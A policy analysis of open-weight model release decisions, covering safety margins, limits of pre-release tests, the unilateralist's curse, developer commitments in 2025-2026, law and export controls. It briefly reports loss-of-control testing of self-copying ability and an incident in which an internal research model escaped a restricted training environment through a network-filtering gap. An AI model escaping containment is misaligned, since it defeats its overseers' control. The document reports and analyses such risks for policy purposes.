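Suppose again that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100, and that evaluators have followed ten earlier models after release. The models' scores eventually exceeded their release-test results by 5, 8, 10, 15, 18, 20, 22, 30, 40 and 80%. These invented increases include both what the testers missed and what people discovered later.

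| Highest score allowed for release | How many of the ten gains would take a model at that score to 100 or more |
|---|---|
| 80 | 3 |
| 75 | 2 |
| 70 | 1 |
| 55 | 0 |

If future gains resemble past ones, a limit of 70 would keep the miss rate below one in six, even for a model at the limit. Lowering the limit to 55 would protect against even the largest gain but block many harmless models. For example, a model that scored 60 would have stayed below 100 after nine of the ten gains. Someone who doubts that AGI is near would probably want the limit at 70 or higher, while someone who expects AGI soon might call even 55 too high, because they expect next year's tools to improve old models more than past tools did.

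Ten models are too few to settle the argument, but tracking published models takes few resources, and sceptics and believers could start now without agreeing on a forecast. They should also track the best modified versions that other people make, because the release test was meant to predict what those versions could do.

Evaluators also need to check the test itself by trying it on models they already know to be dangerous. If it caught 17 out of 17, a miss rate of one in six or higher would be unlikely, because a test that missed that often would catch all 17 less than 5% of the time. One in six is the highest acceptable miss rate if we assume that publishing a dangerous model causes a harm of 60. If the harm were 600, the limit would be one in 60, and the test would have to catch 179 out of 179 to give the same assurance.

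There aren't 179 suitable models, and many versions of a single model would not count as independent cases. Evaluators could instead hide harmless abilities in ordinary models and see how often a separate team found them. This would reveal careless testing, though a real dangerous ability might be harder to find than a planted one. For the most serious harms, developers can't expect a test alone to justify publication, so they would also need a wide margin or defences that work when the test fails.

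### What tests can settle between the camps

People who disagree about how soon AGI will come can all accept the gpt-oss results as evidence about one model, one kind of attacker and the methods of 2025. The results were a poor guide to what open models would do next. In August 2025 no model in the study could get through a simulated network without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 did so once in ten attempts, though on a different network. Running the same tests on each new model can show how fast abilities are growing, but not whether they will keep growing until AGI.

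The tests may also leave out what worries believers most. OpenAI did not try to make gpt-oss better at improving AI, because it thought the model was far from dangerous in this way and that a little extra training would not change that. This was reasonable for a model that did no better than o3 or o4-mini at AI research tasks, but would be much harder to defend for one that could do much of a laboratory's research. Concordia AI did test for loss of control, and found that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy or improve itself. That should reassure believers about V4 Pro, but it has little bearing on its successor.

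Even for the exact model being tested, tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic said that after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

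Zhang suggests that developers make test results easier to interpret by describing the attacker precisely before testing begins, including their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The test can then answer a narrower question than whether the model is safe, such as whether five skilled programmers with $1 million and six months could make it useful for a particular attack. Believers and sceptics could approve the description in advance, just as they could approve the task in a trial with novices.

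If the testers succeeded, both sides would have a strong reason to withhold the weights. If they failed, the sceptic would probably want to publish, but the believer would still worry about what the same five people could do with next year's tools. More testing before release would reduce that worry only slightly, so the two sides would still have to negotiate the size of the margin.

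## Whether release commitments hold when others can publish

A sceptic and a believer might agree on a safety margin and persuade one developer to respect it, but that would not bind other developers. Several companies in the United States and China train models of similar ability. Once any of them publishes its weights, the others can no longer keep that ability private by withholding their own.

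### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten developers each finish an equally dangerous model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. It would be about 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gave this problem its name. In its model, everyone wants what is best for society and nobody's judgement is biased. The group still acts too often, because any member can act alone, so the member with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone, however unfavourable the average estimate is.

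Bostrom and colleagues give an example that resembles a weight release. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine The Progressive then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues don't say that the magazine was wrong, but once it published, the four governments could no longer keep the mechanism secret.

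The unilateralist's curse arises only if publishing would do more harm than good. If a model is harmless, people benefit when the least worried developer publishes it despite the others' excessive caution. A sceptic could therefore accept the arithmetic and still prefer that ten developers can publish rather than one.

### Why disagreement about AGI makes it worse

In the invented release decision, publishing beats holding if p, the probability of the fast future, is below 14.3%. Suppose nine developers put p at 60% and one puts it at 1%. The developer at 1% publishes, and the other nine can't prevent it. If the average of the ten estimates, 54%, were right, publishing would have an expected value of about −28.

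A developer that makes random mistakes 5% of the time will probably judge the next model correctly, but one that doubts AGI is coming will keep publishing, because its belief doesn't change from model to model. The developers that publish will also tend to be the ones that worry least, so few releases will come from people who share the fears of those who expect AGI.

The 40% figure assumes that the developers' mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful because they use many of the same tests. If they all relied on one test and erred only when that test was wrong, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to 5%, but any mistake would lead all ten to publish. In an intermediate case, if a shared flaw misled all ten 3% of the time and separate mistakes raised each developer's total error rate to 5%, the chance of at least one mistaken release would be about 21%.

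Under a reference-based rule, one developer's release makes it easier for others to publish models of the same ability. This makes further releases more likely after a first mistaken one, but doesn't change the chance of that first mistake.

### Remedies and what they cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The simplest is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, for example by having developers exchange test results. But this takes time, some results are dangerous to share, and people often still disagree after hearing all the evidence. That seems likely here, since people who expect AGI soon and people who doubt it can make different forecasts from the same test results.

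Another remedy is for each developer to consider, before publishing, how good the release is likely to be if every other developer has decided against it, since it may be the most optimistic of the group. In one of the paper's examples, the best policy for four developers is to publish only if the estimated value is at least one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) above zero.

The last remedy is deference, in which developers keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". In their toy example, the tallest person decides for everyone. In practice, they suggest deferring to laws and customs that already discourage people from acting alone.

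The table applies the paper's assumptions about errors to four developers. The harmful model's true value is one standard deviation below zero, and the beneficial model's is one standard deviation above zero.

| Rule | Chance that someone publishes the harmful model | Chance that someone publishes the beneficial model |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer follows its own estimate | 50% | 99.9% |
| All four require the higher estimate | 9% | 94% |
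| Three require it and one does not | 21% | 98% |
| One developer decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| All four must approve | 0.06% | 50% |

Requiring a higher estimate works well if every developer does it, but the risk more than doubles if just one doesn't. Each developer also needs to know how many rivals it has and how large their errors tend to be. A forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, stresses that rational people can allow for the unilateralist's curse. But a sceptic who thinks believers are wrong about AGI has no reason to treat the disagreement as a sign that their own estimate is wrong.

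The last row shows the opposite problem. If every developer has a veto, the most worried one decides for everyone, and half of the beneficial models stay private. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse. An international agreement that required every signatory's consent before each release would have this problem.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without general consent have mostly done good. It also quotes a concession in the paper it criticizes that history does not clearly support that paper's principle. This is a fair reason not to apply the principle to everything. The objection is less persuasive for model weights, because a good average record does not make up for one disastrous release that nobody can undo.

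### Clauses that let a promise lapse

Few companies will promise to withhold a model forever while their rivals publish, so some add an escape clause that relaxes the promise if a rival publishes. OpenAI added one in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, which contains its capability thresholds. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

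Escape clauses follow the same reasoning as marginal risk, but they also link the developers' promises. If ten developers all have such a clause, the 40% chance that at least one of them publishes by mistake becomes a 40% chance that all ten promises weaken at once, with the least cautious developer setting the standard for everyone.

A badly written clause could also relax more than the rival's release justifies. A developer might use a rival's strong hacking model as a reason to publish one that is strong in biology, or treat a hosted model as a reason to release weights. A narrower clause would apply only if:

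- anyone can already download the rival's weights
- outside testers have confirmed that the rival's model has the ability in question
- the developer's own model does not exceed the rival's in that ability
- every other threshold stays in force

People who doubt that AGI is near lose little from a release commitment if it lets the developer match what is already public. People who expect AGI soon would still dislike that exception, but perhaps no one would sign a commitment without it.

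### Promises that depend on other promises

Under a reciprocity clause, a developer's promise takes effect only if others make the same promise. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a similar plan. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are good enough before going further. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. The proposal does not yet specify the thresholds or how a developer would pass them.

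A reciprocal commitment can fail to take effect because each developer waits for the others to sign. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 90% chance of being willing to sign. If the agreement requires all ten, it has only a 35% chance of taking effect. If it requires eight, the chance rises to 93%, but up to two developers remain free to publish. These will probably be the developers least worried about publishing, so the agreement may leave out those whose participation matters most.

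An agreement can also collapse later. If it needs eight members and has exactly eight, one departure releases the other seven. A safer version would require members to give, say, six months' notice before leaving, and would keep the others bound during that time.

A developer that breaks a commitment not to release weights is easy to catch, since it can't publish them in secret. But by the time others notice, it is too late to stop the release, so any penalty has to be large enough to deter it. Mengesha's proposed bond, which a company loses if it breaks its word, could work here, though a company that expected to earn billions from a release might be willing to forfeit it.

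Competition law may also treat an agreement among rivals to hold back products as a cartel. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui notes that agreement might be hard to reach.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

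| Developer | Commitment or plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (August 2025) | Judge the model against its own High threshold | OpenAI found even the worst-case version below the threshold and published the weights |
| Meta (April 2026) | Stop development if a critical risk cannot be reduced | Meta changed the rule, and may now continue if risks are "within acceptable levels" |
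| Moonshot, Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Publish by 27 July, with no stated safety condition | Moonshot kept to the date, four days after testers reported that the safeguards had not stopped attempted attacks |
| OpenAI, Astra (August 2026) | Have safeguards in place during development at the Critical level | OpenAI paused some of the work and began rewriting its framework |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Test and strengthen safety controls before publishing | Z.ai published after two weeks |
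| DeepSeek (December 2026) | Apply stricter checks to models that match the best public one | The summary disappeared from DeepSeek's website after a day |

Most of the promises that developers kept required little sacrifice. OpenAI's test supported the release it wanted to make, and Z.ai waited two weeks. None of these cases shows a developer abandoning a planned weight release because the model had crossed a published threshold. Believers would most like to see such a case, but the situation may not have arisen yet.

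Astra is the best evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*), and it paused some of the work. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI described Astra's possible rating and the attack on Hugging Face as the background to a wider slowdown.

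During the slowdown, OpenAI stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it was preparing to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing they need, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had not monitored the model that attacked Hugging Face in this way because it had underestimated what the model could do.

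But OpenAI also decided that the framework no longer suited its models and began to rewrite it. The new rules could be stricter or more lenient. 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI's chief scientist said some of the new protections already went beyond the old framework. But GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September, five weeks after the first announcement, and without the old rules, outsiders would struggle to judge whether the new ones had made that possible.

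### Whether a trigger caused the later slowdowns

OpenAI announced in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). At least one such pause came after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in its network filtering, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. Even in August, when a threshold was involved, Altman said no single event had been decisive and that he was responding to a series of research findings.

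On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training run of its next leading model from November to January. He said that no incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). More than 100 technical employees moved from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

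Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model shows that a company will sometimes delay a release voluntarily, even within two weeks of going public. It doesn't show that if-then commitments work, because Anthropic had not announced a condition that would trigger a delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but nobody outside the company can check what would satisfy it.

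Outsiders also find it hard to tell a safety pause from an ordinary setback. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some people suspected OpenAI's August pause was marketing, or feared that companies would use safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. The timing counts somewhat against this, since investors were already disappointed by OpenAI's growth. A trigger that the company had published in advance would be much better evidence that a pause was for safety.

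These slowdowns concern training, and neither company publishes the weights of its best models. They are relevant to weight releases mainly because they show what companies do when a promise is hard to keep. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A developer of open models could make the same argument about its own rivals.

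### What law adds

A law can bind the developer that would not have signed a voluntary agreement, at least within one country's reach.

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. If it does, the developer must also test the model, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

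The EU AI Act doesn't forbid anyone to publish weights. It allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but for weights the useful provisions are the duties that apply before release.

In the United States, Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government block the training or deployment of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. To work for weights, such a law would have to count publication as deployment, require a decision beforehand, and give no credit for safeguards that a downloader could easily remove. Anthropic, Amodei's company, has an interest in limits on open competitors, which is a reason to have someone else choose the thresholds.

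Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels, just as developers of closed models should.

### Export controls after publication

Export controls are a quick way to restrict a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

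An order like that can't switch off a downloaded model. American export rules have also tended not to restrict published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that a January 2025 rule covered the weights of certain advanced closed models but excluded published ones. The Trump administration dropped that rule a few months later.

Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. These could include the chips needed to run the largest models and the companies that host them. Controls on either become less useful as developers fit the same ability into smaller models, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

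American officials have threatened further action against Chinese models. An essay in Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting them, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table". More than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter opposing broad restrictions. Liability for hosts would achieve little for people who expect AGI soon, because a criminal could rent the same model from a host elsewhere. It would also deprive American businesses of cheap models, which would be a large loss to people who doubt that AGI is near.

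In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) more modestly proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 the department had published only three assessments, all weeks or months late. Faster assessments would help defenders prepare, which both camps want, but they would still come after the weights were public.

### What China might do

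The common objection to American limits on releasing model weights is that Chinese companies would publish theirs anyway. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would push users towards Chinese models. This objection resembles an escape clause that lets a company drop its limits if competitors publish, but applies to a whole country. In both cases, the reasoning makes more sense for abilities that rivals' models already have than for those they don't.

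It also assumes that China will never limit its own companies. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided whether to do so. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, but also for security, controllability and better protection against loss of control. The government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so Webster infers that Beijing considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

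Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would turn the Chinese government against open models, because it already monitors the country's internet so closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. But open models also bring Chinese companies customers and goodwill abroad, and let other firms serve users whom the Chinese companies don't have enough chips to serve.

If Webster is right, the two governments might find it easiest to agree on abilities that threaten both of them, such as making biological weapons. They wouldn't have to agree about AGI or open models in general. An essay in Lawfare also rejects the idea that the United States shouldn't regulate because China won't. DeepSeek's tiers and Z.ai's delay are some evidence for the essay's view, though both were company decisions and are easy to reverse.

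### A trade that might suit both camps

American AI companies want Congress to protect them from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including attempts to copy their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this protection, called a safe harbour, on the condition that companies publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

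This would give sceptics the commitment to publish that most thresholds lack. Small companies could plan around the releases, and users would have an alternative to Chinese models. Believers would get independent evaluations, and the companies could cooperate on safety with less legal risk. Only companies that wanted the protection would have to take part.

The main danger of committing to a release schedule is that an evaluator who knows a release is due in March will be under pressure to pass the model by then. A company should therefore keep its legal protection when a model genuinely fails its evaluation, perhaps by publishing an older or weaker model instead. The protection also has to be narrow, or the largest companies could use it to keep prices high and competitors out. The commitment wouldn't bind foreign developers.

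Of the legal measures, this bargain and a duty to test before publication seem the most acceptable to both camps. Under the duty, sceptics would lose some weeks and pay for the tests, and believers would get a chance to find a danger while someone can still act on it. Both camps could also accept a power to block releases if it covered only a few named abilities and officials had to decide by a deadline. Requiring a licence for every open model would burden sceptics far more.

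### Who may reopen a policy, and when

Any of these rules will need revision, because tests become outdated and defences improve. But a rule gives little protection if its opponents can reopen it whenever they like.

Suppose a review gets the answer wrong one time in ten. Someone who wanted a dangerous model published and could demand another review after every defeat would have a 65% chance of winning at least once in ten independent reviews. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with repeated attempts in place of many developers. Limiting reviews to one a year would reduce the chance to 27% over three years. The same limit would protect sceptics from believers who demanded a new investigation each time a model passed.

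The developer shouldn't be the only one to decide, since it has the most to gain from a lenient rule. A standing panel that includes sceptics, believers and specialists in the relevant danger would be better. It should decide by majority or by something like five votes out of seven. If one member could approve a change, the most extreme member would control the policy, while a single-member veto might keep the policy from ever changing.

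The panel could list in advance the evidence that justifies an extra review:

- a trial showing that a model helps novices much more, or much less, than expected
- an incident in which investigators have established what a model contributed
- measurements of how much downloaders have improved earlier models
- a defence that testers have tried and failed to get past
- a large, measured speed-up in AI research

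A new forecast of AGI would not be enough by itself, because either camp could produce one at any time.

Some of this evidence could come from outside evaluators working inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced a pilot with four outside organisations, including METR. The pilot's procedures cover disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings. Both camps should find such evidence easier to trust than a company's own account, though OpenAI set up the pilot.

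The release rule in force when a model's testing begins should apply to that model, and any more lenient rule should apply only to later models, so that a developer can't loosen a threshold after seeing the results. An urgent tightening could take effect at once, but it should lapse after perhaps 60 days unless the panel confirms it. Otherwise, people who expect AGI soon could use repeated emergency restrictions to create a permanent ban.

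A rival's release could be handled in the same way. It would require the panel to decide within, say, 14 days whether the rival's model really had the same ability, and the other developers would still have to hold their weights until the panel decided. The public would lose little by waiting, since people could already use the rival's model. One developer's mistake would also no longer release all the others from their promises.
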